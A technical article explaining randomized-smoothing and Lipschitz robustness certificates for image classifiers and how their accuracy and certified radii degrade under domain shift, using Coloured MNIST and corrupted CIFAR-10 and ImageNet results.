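# Certified robustness of classifiers under domain shift

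## What a robustness certificate says, and about which inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "stop sign" to a photograph. A robustness certificate is a proof that the classifier will give one particular input the same label under every change to that input below a stated size. Researchers developed these proofs to defend against deliberate tampering, and they usually test certified classifiers on images of the same kind as the training images. Classifiers in use meet other kinds of images too. A hospital may buy a model that was trained on another hospital's scans, and a model trained in a simulator may be used on a real road. Such a change in the data is called a domain shift. It affects the proof, the correctness of the labels and the published accuracy figures in different ways.

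Concern about tampering dates from the early 2010s, when two groups independently found that a neural network can change its answer when someone alters the input too slightly for a human to notice, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) defines an input x′ as an adversarial example for x if d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier, d is a measure of distance and ε is a small positive number. This definition requires only that the classifier's answer change, and does not involve the true label of x. The paper's example is a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after someone adds faint noise.

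The distance d is most often Euclidean, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 is enough to take a single value from black to full brightness. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) calculate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the same distance is also enough to shift 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the usual scale of 255.

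Early defences were empirical. In adversarial training, for example, developers search for adversarial examples while the network learns and add them to the training set. A network that withstands every known attack may still fail against a stronger one, as many published defences did. Certified defences instead prove robustness, and there are four main ways to obtain such a proof.

Exact verification encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints. A solver then either proves that no perturbation within the radius changes the label or finds one that does. This problem is NP-complete for common network designs, so the method is limited to fairly small networks. Bound propagation needs less computation. For each layer in turn, it computes a set containing every output that a perturbed input could produce there. If every output in the final set gives the same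 label, the input is certified. Because the sets are larger than necessary, the method often fails to certify inputs that are stable.

A Lipschitz network limits, by design, how fast its scores can change as the input changes. Let L be its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, and let M be the margin between the two highest class scores. No perturbation shorter than M/(√2·L) can change the label. One pass through the network gives M, and the design of the layers fixes L, usually at 1. Without this limit, a large margin is little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary network whose margin of 10.2 on one small photograph falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same photograph.

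Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, however large, and much of the research on certified classifiers under domain shift builds on it. Smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for Euclidean perturbations, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

### From a vote to a radius

Smoothing starts from an ordinary classifier f, the base classifier, and makes a new one, the smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often when one adds random noise to x. Nobody can compute that frequency exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

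1. Make 100 copies of x and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Run the copies through f and note the most frequent class. Call it A.
2. Make n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many of them f labels A.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability that f returns A under noise. The bound is a binomial confidence limit, wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
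4. If p is above one half, return the label A and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Otherwise abstain.

With at least 99.9% confidence, g then assigns A to every input that lies closer to x than R.

A vote at x constrains the votes at nearby inputs because moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is short compared with σ. Cohen and colleagues showed that, of all the base classifiers that return A with probability p around x, the one that loses the most votes in the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Along that direction, the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve of width σ, and the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, A's share of the vote in this worst case is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly as long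 as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). In a two-class problem, the vote alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because for any longer δ there is some base classifier with the same vote at x and a different label at x + δ.

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. If p falls to 0.70, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.52 and the radius is about 0.13. The label is the same in both cases, but the radius shrinks by more than three quarters.

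This formula treats all the votes that A did not get as votes for a single rival, so the runner-up's share is at most 1 − p. With an upper bound q on the runner-up's actual share, the radius becomes R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). For p = 0.70 and q = 0.10, this raises the radius from 0.13 to about 0.23. The two-share radius is never smaller than the single-share radius, and *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that it can be positive even where A has less than half the votes. The single-share version is still more common because it needs only one confidence bound.

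The number of samples also limits R. If all n noisy copies come out as A, the strongest available conclusion is that p is at least α^(1/n), so R cannot exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, this ceiling is about 3.2σ for 10,000 samples and 3.8σ for 100,000, or 0.80 and 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Extra samples help little, since even ten million would raise the ceiling only to about 4.8σ. The ceiling is visible in the results of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which used 10,000 samples on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. With σ = 0.25, one smoothed classifier labelled 35.3% of the test images correctly with a radius of at least 0.75, and none with a radius of 1.0.

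A larger σ also raises it, but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were right on 67% of unperturbed images at σ = 0.25 and on 44% at σ = 1. Noise this strong also produces images unlike those in an ordinary training set, so developers train the base classifier on noisy copies. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, describe this difficulty as a very specific kind of distribution shift, one that the certification method produces.

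### What holds on a new domain and what can fail

A domain is a joint distribution of inputs and labels, such as photographs from one hospital with their diagnoses, or drawings in one style with the names of what they depict. The classifier learns on a source domain and is then used on a target domain. Discussions of certified robustness often conflate four things that are affected differently by the change of domain: the pointwise certificate, the correctness of the certified label, the averages that researchers publish, and the set of perturbations that the certificate covers.

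The pointwise certificate, that g gives the same label everywhere within R of x, holds at any input in any domain. The theorem behind smoothing applies to any function f and any input x, whether a drawing, an X-ray or television static. The 0.1% chance of error comes from the noise samples, so it does not grow on unfamiliar inputs. Programming mistakes are a separate risk. Brau and colleagues report exploitable flaws in the reference code of one Lipschitz method, but those would also do harm on the source domain. The radius can change under domain shift. If unfamiliar images bring the vote down from 0.99 to 0.70, the radius shrinks from 0.58 to 0.13, and below one half the procedure abstains. An operator can see this happen, because computing a radius requires no true labels.

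A robustness certificate does not guarantee that the predicted label is correct, on the source domain or any other. Brau and colleagues write that if a model is "confidently wrong" at x, a certificate guarantees only that it stays so throughout a neighbourhood of x. To certify correctness, a method would need access to the true label at the moment of prediction. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything, for example, has votes that all agree under noise, so at σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples it gets the maximum radius of 0.95 on every input in every domain, including pictures of dogs. Real classifiers are less extreme, but they too can produce large certified radii around mistakes when they respond firmly to something that no longer goes with the label. The size of the radius does not distinguish these mistakes from correct answers.

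Correctness enters through the averages. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The average certified radius, or ACR, is the mean radius over a test set, usually with wrong predictions counted as zero:

ACR = (1/N) Σ R(xᵢ)·1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where N is the number of test inputs, yᵢ is the true label of xᵢ and the bracket is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Both quantities are averages over one distribution, the one that supplied the test set. Nothing about them carries over to another distribution by itself, and they can fall there even though every single certificate remains valid. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, describe two ways in which this happens. A wrong prediction contributes a radius of zero, and a correct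 prediction with a weaker vote contributes a smaller radius than before.

ACR mixes these two losses in one number. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) also prove, in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, that a classifier which always returns the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noise samples. For a balanced two-class problem at σ = 1, they compare this constant classifier, which is wrong on half the inputs, with one that is right on every input with a vote share of 0.9. The constant classifier has the higher ACR at 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the lower at 100, and the higher again at 200. Comparing ACR between two domains therefore means little without also comparing plain accuracy.

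Certified classifiers have improved a good deal on test images from the same collection as their training images, which is the setting for all the figures here. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports 74%, 64% and 29% at the same radii, using a denoising network placed in front of the classifier. These figures come from only 100 ImageNet images, so each could be off by nearly ten points. Lipschitz networks are behind at large radii, but their certificates involve no sampling and so cannot fail by chance. The largest networks in *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) have two billion parameters and reach 41.2% on ImageNet at a radius of about 0.14 and 22.4% at radius 1. On the easier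 CIFAR-10, a smaller version reaches 81.7% at radius 0.14 and 55.8% at 0.42.

Nearly all of this work uses a Euclidean ball as the set of perturbations, and the changes between domains mostly fall outside it. Suppose the light is slightly better and every value in a 32 by 32 colour image goes up by 0.1. People would hardly remark on it. The image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so it has moved a distance of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, ignoring pixels that were already nearly white. At σ = 0.25, the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify is 0.95. A radius of 0.5 covers a uniform brightening of about 0.009 per value, a little over two steps out of 255.

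The classifier has little guaranteed tolerance for brightness changes, even though it votes on heavily noisy copies of the image. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of about 13.9, well beyond the brightness change's 5.5. But the noise is spread over 3,072 directions and moves the image by only about 0.25 along any one of them, while the whole length of a lighting change lies in a single direction. More noise would not solve the problem, because a radius of 5.5 would require σ of at least 1.45 and a unanimous vote. At σ = 1, the off-the-shelf CIFAR-10 classifier that Sun, Mao and Vechev tested already had only 48% accuracy on unperturbed images and about 2% certified accuracy at radius 2.5.

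The brightened image probably often keeps the original image's label, but the certificate at the original image doesn't show whether it does. A new certificate at the brightened image would cover a small ball around that image, with whatever label the classifier gives it.

### Kinds of shift, and what data the developer has

How much goes wrong depends on what changes between source and target. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that labels each input stays the same, as when the target has brighter photographs of the same ten kinds of object. In a correlation shift, the correlation between the label and a feature that does not determine it changes, as when red digits are mostly low numbers in the source and mostly high ones in the target. Qiao and colleagues explain the distinction causally, with causal factors such as an object's shape determining the label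 in every domain, while factors such as the background are only correlated with the label, in ways that differ between domains.

The categories overlap. If shape always settled the label of a digit, a change in the colours would also count as a covariate shift, because the rule from the full image to the label would be unchanged. The distinction is still useful for guessing how a certified classifier will fail. Unfamiliar images with no misleading cue in them tend to split the vote, which gives small radii and abstentions. A misleading cue can leave the vote as lopsided as before and turn it towards the wrong class. (The covariate shift in the title of Hedayatnia and colleagues is neither a new hospital nor a new style. It is the mismatch between real images and the cleaned-up ones that their own noise remover passes to the classifier.)

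In domain generalization, the developer has data from one or more source domains but none from the target. In domain adaptation, the developer also has some target data, often without labels. With a labelled target sample, the developer can measure certified accuracy on the target directly, within sampling error. With an unlabelled sample, the developer can compute the radii and see how often the classifier abstains, but can't tell how many of the certified labels are correct. With no target data, the developer can measure none of these, and any guarantee about certified accuracy on the target has to rest on an assumption about how the target relates to the source.

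## A classifier that certifies the wrong feature: coloured digits

Coloured MNIST is an artificial data set with a severe correlation shift. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), adapting MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each digit is coloured red or green, and the task is to classify it as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). In the training images low digits are mostly green and high digits mostly red, while in the test images this correlation is reversed.

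Qiao and colleagues used this data set to measure how reversing the colours affects certified classifiers. They had two training domains of 25,000 images each and a test domain of 10,000. The colour agrees with the label (green for low, red for high) in 20,000 images of the first training domain (80%) and 22,500 of the second (90%), but in only 1,000 of the test images (10%). A classifier that used only colour would be right on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images.

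The original data set also has noisy labels. Before choosing the colours, Arjovsky and colleagues flipped each label with probability 0.25, so that a 3 sometimes counts as a high digit, and they matched the colour to the flipped label. The expected accuracy of a classifier that ignores colour is therefore at most 75% in any domain. Newer work such as *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) keeps the same flips. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), a classifier trained to ignore colour has a worst-case error of about 0.25.

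Qiao and colleagues do not mention the label flips, but their results only make sense if the labels were flipped. On MNIST without colours, their classifier was right on 72.03% of the test images, close to the 73.0% that Arjovsky and colleagues got from a network that saw only greyscale images with noisy labels. Smoothed classifiers do far better with clean labels. *SmoothMix* (2021) reports about 99% at the same level of smoothing noise, on the harder task of telling all ten digits apart. The calculations below assume that a quarter of the labels are wrong.

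The noise makes colour a better predictor of the label than shape during training. Over the two training domains together, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape 75% of the time. When the two disagree, the odds are 17 to 9 in favour of colour, so the most accurate rule for the training data always follows colour. A network that minimizes its training error will learn something close to this rule. The ordinary, unsmoothed network of Arjovsky and colleagues had 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% on the test domain.

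### How much of the loss is accuracy and how much is radius

Qiao and colleagues report a test accuracy of 21.01% and an ACR of 0.07 on the reversed colours with smoothing at σ = 0.25, compared with 72.03% and 0.37 on plain MNIST. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy on either.

Because wrong predictions count as zero in the ACR, it splits into two factors:

ACR = (share of correct predictions) × (mean radius among correct predictions).

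The mean radius among correct predictions is about 0.51 on plain MNIST (0.37/0.72). On the reversed colours it is about 0.35, using the 21.01% accuracy and the more exact ACR of 0.0744 from the paper's fuller results. Both factors would then have fallen, accuracy by about 70% and the radius by about 30%.

In those fuller results, however, only 11.7% of predictions are correct for what appears to be the same classifier. This gives a mean radius of 0.64, which is larger than on plain MNIST. Qiao and colleagues do not explain why the two accuracies differ, but the 21.01% may be the accuracy of the base classifier without noise. The 11.7% is the better match for the ACR, since both describe the smoothed classifier. If we use it, wrong labels account for the whole fall in ACR, and the remaining correct predictions had stronger votes on average than those on plain MNIST.

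Votes can still be weaker on individual images, particularly where colour and shape suggest different labels. In training images where the two agree, the label they suggest is right 94% of the time. Where they conflict, the label suggested by colour is right only 65% of the time. A network that has learned these probabilities will have a smaller margin between its class scores on conflicting images, so noise will reverse more of its votes. The shift also makes conflicts more common, from about a third of training images to 70% of test images.

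### Four training methods on the reversed colours

Qiao and colleagues compared four ways of training the base classifier for smoothing. Gaussian, the original method, trains on noisy copies of each image. MACER adds a term that rewards a larger approximate certified radius. SmoothAdv searches for adversarial examples against the smoothed classifier and trains on them. Consistency penalizes predictions that vary between noisy copies of the same image. Jeong and Shin (2020) proposed it in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*.

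The table gives their certified accuracy on the reversed colours at σ = 0.25, in per cent, for four radii. The last column is the ACR divided by the accuracy at radius 0.

| Training method | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | ACR | Mean radius when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 11.7 | 9.2 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 0.074 | 0.64 |
| MACER | 11.2 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 0.083 | 0.74 |
| SmoothAdv | 17.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 0.073 | 0.41 |
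| Consistency | 10.7 | 10.6 | 10.5 | 10.1 | 0.100 | 0.93 |

Consistency has the lowest accuracy of the four and the highest ACR. Its few correct predictions have a mean radius of 0.93, just under the maximum of 0.95 possible with 100,000 noise samples. Certifying a radius of 0.9 at this σ requires more than 99.98% of an image's noisy copies to get the same label, and 10.1% of the test images do so with the correct label.

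This is almost exactly the share of test images whose colour still agrees with the label. The classifier has probably learned the colour rule and applies it with near-unanimous votes to every image, so that most of its certificates are for the wrong class. This is an inference, because Qiao and colleagues do not report how many images were certified for the wrong class, but the evidence for it is good. The test set has 5,000 images of each class, so a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right on half the images. A classifier that is right on only 10.7% must either abstain on many images or rely on a misleading feature, and colour is the feature whose relationship to the label is reversed in the test set. The classifier is unlikely to have abstained on many images, because with 100,000 samples the procedure abstains only when the vote is very nearly tied.

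The label noise allows a rough estimate of the radii around the mistakes. The colour rule classifies every red 3 in the test set as "high". A few are labelled "high" because of a random flip and count as correct, but most are labelled "low" and count as errors. Nothing in the image shows which labels were flipped, so the classifier cannot give large radii to the red 3s labelled "high" and small radii to the rest.

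Images like the red 3s labelled high, where colour matches the label and shape does not, make up about 2.5% of the test set. The Consistency curve falls by only 0.6 percentage points between radius 0 and radius 0.9, so at least three quarters of these images must keep a radius of 0.9. The images with the same conflict and the opposite label, about 67.5% of the test set, should have similar radii. Together with the images on which colour and shape are both wrong, this suggests that between 70% and 90% of the test set has a certificate of radius 0.9 for the wrong class. If that is right, an operator looking only at the radii would have concluded that the classifier was working very well.

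The other three curves slope downwards, and SmoothAdv's is the steepest. SmoothAdv gets 17.7% of the images right at radius 0, so it must have labelled at least 7.7% of the test set correctly even though the colour indicated a different label. Its certified accuracy falls to 9.2% at radius 0.3, so few of these predictions can have been firm. This fits the expectation that votes weaken where shape and colour conflict.

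Less noise gives slightly better accuracy. At σ = 0.12, the accuracy at radius 0 is 18.1% for Gaussian, 23.6% for MACER, 27.2% for SmoothAdv and 12.1% for Consistency. All four figures fall towards 10% when σ rises to 0.25. A likely reason is that noise obscures the shape of a pen stroke sooner than the overall colour of the digit. If so, raising the noise to certify a larger radius also makes the classifier rely more on the colour rule.

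### Why better certificates on the source can leave the failure in place

Colour is an easy feature to certify. Suppose a digit fills 100 pixels of a 28 by 28 image with pure red, and a simple rule compares the total amount of red with the total amount of green. The smallest change that reverses the rule's answer has a Euclidean length of 100/√(2 × 784), or about 2.5. That is ten times the noise level at σ = 0.25, so practically every noisy copy gets the same answer and the certificate reaches its maximum. Shape can be harder to certify, because a 4 and a 9 may differ by only a few pixels at the top of the digit.

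On images coloured like the training set, a colour rule with the maximum radius everywhere would have a certified accuracy of 85% and an ACR of about 0.81. A shape rule could reach at most 75% and 0.71, even with equally unanimous votes. A developer who chose between them by certified performance on source data would choose the colour rule. On the reversed colours, the colour rule's ACR would drop to about 0.10, which matches Consistency's measured ACR, while the shape rule's would stay at 0.71.

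Improvements in training for smoothing mostly act on the strength of the vote, whatever the vote is for. The loss function of Jeong and Shin shows this clearly. For an image x with label y it is the average, over random noise δ, of

ℓ(F(x + δ), y) + λ·ℓ(F(x + δ), F̄(x)),

where F gives the class probabilities, F̄(x) is their average over the noisy copies, ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The label appears only in the first term. The second term, which is the method's contribution, pulls each noisy copy towards the average prediction, and it does so just as strongly when that prediction is wrong. On data where the first term already favours colour, the penalty makes the colour rule more stable.

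None of this is visible on ordinary MNIST. At σ = 0.25, *SmoothMix* measured an ACR of 0.911 for Gaussian training, 0.920 for MACER, 0.928 for Consistency and 0.932 for SmoothAdv, all with accuracies above 99%. SmoothAdv has the highest ACR of the four on that test but the lowest on the reversed colours.

Ranking methods by ACR may make matters worse. Sun and colleagues note that raising the vote on an image from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Methods designed to achieve a high ACR therefore gain most from images that are already easy. Sun and colleagues found that these methods consistently did worse than plain Gaussian training on the hard images in CIFAR-10, which the base classifier usually gets wrong under noise. For a classifier that has started to rely on colour, the hard images in Coloured MNIST are the 7,500 training images with the unexpected colour.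 These are the only training images that contradict the colour rule, so a method that gives them little weight is even less likely to correct the classifier's reliance on colour.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) studied theoretically whether robust training increases the use of misleading features. They used a linear model in which "core" features determine the output and "spurious" features are merely correlated with the core ones. They showed that training against Euclidean perturbations amounts to penalising the Euclidean length of the model's weights. If a core feature and a spurious one are almost copies of each other, a weight of 1 on the core feature alone has length 1, while a weight of ½ on each has length 0.71 and predicts nearly as well on the source. The penalty therefore moves weight onto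 the spurious feature. If the limit is instead on the largest change to any single feature, the penalty is on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 in both cases, and the incentive disappears unless the spurious feature has a larger scale.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested twenty adversarially trained image classifiers on five benchmarks. These classifiers relied on backgrounds more than ordinarily trained ones did, especially after training against Euclidean perturbations. However, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that perturbations with a limit on each feature can reduce reliance on a spurious feature if its correlation with the label is moderate or the core feature is easy to separate. Their evidence comes from linear classifiers and synthetic data.

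Neither paper studies certificates, and the coloured digits do not show the effect that Moayeri and colleagues describe. Of the four methods, only SmoothAdv trains on adversarial examples with a Euclidean limit. It classified more of the reversed images correctly than the others did at both noise levels, but 27.2% is still far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The training data contain a hint that colour is unreliable, because colour matches the label in 80% of one domain and 90% of the other, while shape matches the label equally often in both. None of the four methods uses the division into domains, but GLEAN, proposed by Qiao and colleagues, does, and it correctly classifies 66.1% of the reversed images at σ = 0.25.

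## Certified classifiers in fog, frost and blur

Fog, blur and camera noise make an image harder to read without changing its label, so they are a covariate shift. Unlike the reversed colours of Coloured MNIST, they don't mislead a classifier with a cue that used to predict the label and now predicts the opposite. Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022), in *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, measured what fog, blur and other corruptions do to smoothed classifiers. A first version appeared as *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021).

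Their main test was CIFAR-10-C, which contains 75 altered copies of the CIFAR-10 test set, one for each of 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. The images keep their original labels, so accuracy and ACR are as easy to measure as on clean images. They trained base classifiers at σ = 0.25 with three of the methods used on the coloured digits (Gaussian, MACER and SmoothAdv). For each corruption and severity, they certified 500 images, with 100,000 noise samples per image.

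### Losses by spatial frequency

A Fourier transform splits an image into striped patterns that add up to the original. The spatial frequency of a pattern is the number of times its stripes repeat across the image. In an image 32 pixels wide, the frequency ranges from 0 (uniform brightness) to 16 (stripes one pixel wide). Low frequencies carry the broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail and grain.

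Sun, Mehra and colleagues compared the average spectra of the corrupted images by eye and sorted the 15 corruptions into three rough groups:

- High frequency: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, pixelation and JPEG compression.
- Middle frequency: defocus, frosted-glass, motion and zoom blur, and elastic distortion.
- Low frequency: brightness, fog, frost, snow and reduced contrast.

The table gives the ACR for each group, averaged over the five severities, and for the two most harmful corruptions.

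| Training method | Clean images | High | Middle | Low | Fog | Reduced contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 0.187 | 0.137 |
| MACER | 0.539 | 0.501 | 0.436 | 0.344 | 0.232 | 0.185 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.427 | 0.325 | 0.222 | 0.175 |

Gaussian training, MACER and SmoothAdv all lose 6 to 8% of their clean-image average certified radius (ACR) on high-frequency corruptions and 35 to 37% on low-frequency ones. MACER and SmoothAdv have a higher ACR than Gaussian training in every column, but they lose about the same proportion of it when images are corrupted.

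The low-frequency group is very uneven. With Gaussian training, fog costs 59% of the ACR and reduced contrast 70%, but brightness only 5%.

The losses are larger on ImageNet. According to the supplement to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, a Gaussian-trained classifier with σ = 0.5 has an ACR of 0.600 on clean photographs and an average of 0.256 over the same 15 corruptions. In fog its ACR is 0.013, which means it has almost no certified robustness.

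Certificates that do not use smoothing show the same weakness. The supplement includes a small network certified by bound propagation. At a perturbation size of 0.25, its certified accuracy is 39.1% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 37.0% on high-frequency corruptions and 24.9% on low-frequency ones. The corresponding figures for a smoothed network of the same design are 65.0%, 61.6% and 42.8%. Both networks lose about a third of their certified accuracy on low-frequency corruptions.

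### The highest severity

Sun, Mehra and colleagues report that a group's ACR falls by up to 54.0% at the highest severity. A separate measurement by Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) agrees well with this. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* reports their results for seven training methods on CIFAR-10-C at each severity. The next table shows their figures for Gaussian training at σ = 0.25 and the highest severity, with the mean radius calculated from the other two columns.

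| Test images | Accuracy (%) | ACR | Mean radius when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.6 | 0.424 | 0.55 |
| High frequency | 68.6 | 0.390 | 0.57 |
| Middle frequency | 63.4 | 0.314 | 0.49 |
| Low frequency | 46.8 | 0.190 | 0.41 |
| Fog | 31 | 0.078 | 0.25 |
| Reduced contrast | 18 | 0.046 | 0.26 |

Average certified radius (ACR) is 55% below its clean value on the low-frequency group of corruptions and 8% below on the high-frequency group. Severity matters much less for some corruptions than for others. From the lowest severity level to the highest, ACR falls from 0.420 to 0.405 under JPEG compression, but from 0.360 to 0.078 in fog. None of the seven training methods has an ACR above 0.112 in the thickest fog, although their clean ACRs range from 0.420 to 0.562.

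Both factors of the ACR fall on the low-frequency group, as accuracy drops by 39% and the mean radius among correct predictions by 27%. On the reversed colours, by contrast, the Consistency classifier's few correct predictions had nearly the maximum radius. Fog seems to split the vote, as expected for unfamiliar images without a misleading cue. An operator with no labels might therefore notice the problem from the shrinking radii, although Jeong and colleagues do not report the radii around wrong predictions.

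These figures come from only 100 images per corruption and severity, so the 31% accuracy in fog could be off by about nine points. The same paper also tests on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, using all 10,000 test images for each corruption. Fog gives the lowest ACR of the 15 corruptions. With Gaussian training, ACR falls from 0.911 on clean digits to 0.116 in fog, and accuracy falls to 54.7%. SmoothMix, another training method, has a higher ACR on clean digits (0.932) but classifies only 24.8% of foggy digits correctly.

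### Adding one frequency at a time

Fog and JPEG compression differ in more than their spatial frequency. To isolate its effect, Sun, Mehra and colleagues used a test called Fourier sensitivity analysis:

1. Choose one frequency and one direction, and make the striped pattern that contains nothing else, scaled to a Euclidean length of 1.
2. Multiply the pattern by 4, give it a random sign and add it to each of 200 test images, treating the colour channels separately.
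3. Run the usual certification on the altered images and compute the ACR.
4. Repeat this for every frequency and direction, and plot the results as a heat map with the lowest frequencies in the centre and the highest at the edges.

For all three training methods, the ACR is high near the edges of the map and below 0.3 throughout the low-to-middle range. Adding a pattern of length 4 moves the image well outside its certified radius, so these drops in ACR do not contradict any certificate.

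### Why training on noise could have this effect

Most of the content of a natural photograph is at low frequencies, and its strength falls steeply as frequency rises. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it hides the fine detail in an image but leaves the broad shapes fairly readable. A base classifier trained on noisy copies gains little from the fine detail and learns to rely on the broad shapes instead. Extra high-frequency disturbance then does little damage, whereas low-frequency disturbance changes the features the classifier uses.

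Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) provide some evidence for this account in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*. They added a term to the training loss that steers a network towards low-frequency or high-frequency features, and measured accuracy without certificates. Adversarially trained networks steered towards low frequencies correctly classified 56.6% of foggy images and 42.0% of low-contrast ones, compared with 67.2% and 50.9% for those steered towards high frequencies. Some of the difference may be chance, because the results for the high-frequency networks varied by three or four points between training runs. Those networks were also about three points more accurate on clean images. For networks with ordinary training, steering towards low frequencies made almost no difference in fog.

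Gaussian noise is probably not the only cause of low accuracy in fog and at reduced contrast. Chan and colleagues also tested networks trained on adversarial examples but not on Gaussian noise. Their accuracy was 79.3% on clean images, 56.4% in fog and 41.2% at reduced contrast, averaged over severities. The Gaussian-trained smoothed classifier of Jeong and colleagues has very similar accuracies of 76.6%, 52.4% and 39.4%, while an ordinary network gets 93.1%, 86.2% and 75.1%. Training a network to ignore small changes, with either method, also seems to make it worse at recognising faint images.

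The ordinary network's results also show that the foggy images are still recognisable. Sun, Mehra and colleagues make a similar argument, using other networks that keep their accuracy on low-frequency corruptions. They conclude that the fall in certified robustness comes from a shortcoming of the certified methods. This is convincing for accuracy but less so for the radius, because any smoothed classifier would lose some of it.

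If an image's contrast falls to a quarter, the differences between its pixels shrink to a quarter, but the smoothing noise stays at σ = 0.25. For the base classifier, this is as hard as classifying the original image under noise of σ = 1. Jeong and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.511 for Gaussian training at σ = 1 on clean images. The radii shrink in proportion to the contrast, which gives an ACR of 0.511/4, or about 0.13. So even a base classifier trained specially for quarter-contrast images would be expected to have an ACR 70% below the 0.424 that Gaussian training reaches at full contrast.

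Fog also reduces contrast, so part of its effect probably has the same explanation. The Fourier test is better evidence of a frequency bias because it adds a pattern without reducing the contrast of the original image.

### FourierMix

Sun, Mehra and colleagues proposed a remedy called FourierMix, which makes extra training images by altering every frequency in an original image. It multiplies the strength of each frequency by a random factor, between 0.4 and 1.6 at the strongest setting, and shifts each frequency's stripes sideways by up to an eighth of a cycle. It then blends the result with the original and a geometrically distorted copy, such as a rotated one.

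Training on these images also uses a penalty with two levels. The first works like the consistency penalty of Jeong and Shin. The second penalizes differences between the average predictions for the original image and for its FourierMix variants.

The table compares the ACR of four training schemes at σ = 0.25. The last column is the average over a second collection of ten other corruptions.

| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Low frequency | Fog | Second collection |
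|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.187 | 0.314 |
| Gaussian with consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.439 | 0.346 | 0.235 | 0.393 |
| FourierMix without penalty | 0.455 | 0.388 | 0.326 | 0.220 | 0.348 |
| FourierMix with two-level penalty | 0.535 | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.275 | 0.419 |

The full method improves on Gaussian training by 27% on CIFAR-10-C and by 33% on the second collection. The older consistency penalty alone gives about four fifths of the gain on CIFAR-10-C. But it raises the ACR on clean images by as much as on the low-frequency group, which stays 35% below the clean value. FourierMix narrows this gap to 28%. On ImageNet, FourierMix adds very little to a consistency penalty (an average ACR of 0.399 against 0.395), and its ACR in fog is still only 0.041.

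Jeong and colleagues obtained gains of similar size without such images. Their method relaxes the training objective for images that the base classifier often misclassifies under noise, and searches for the most damaging noise for images that the classifier reliably gets right. This raised the average ACR on CIFAR-10-C from 0.343 to 0.475 and narrowed the gap on the low-frequency group from 36% to 30%. In the thickest fog, the ACR was 0.104, still 81% below the clean value.

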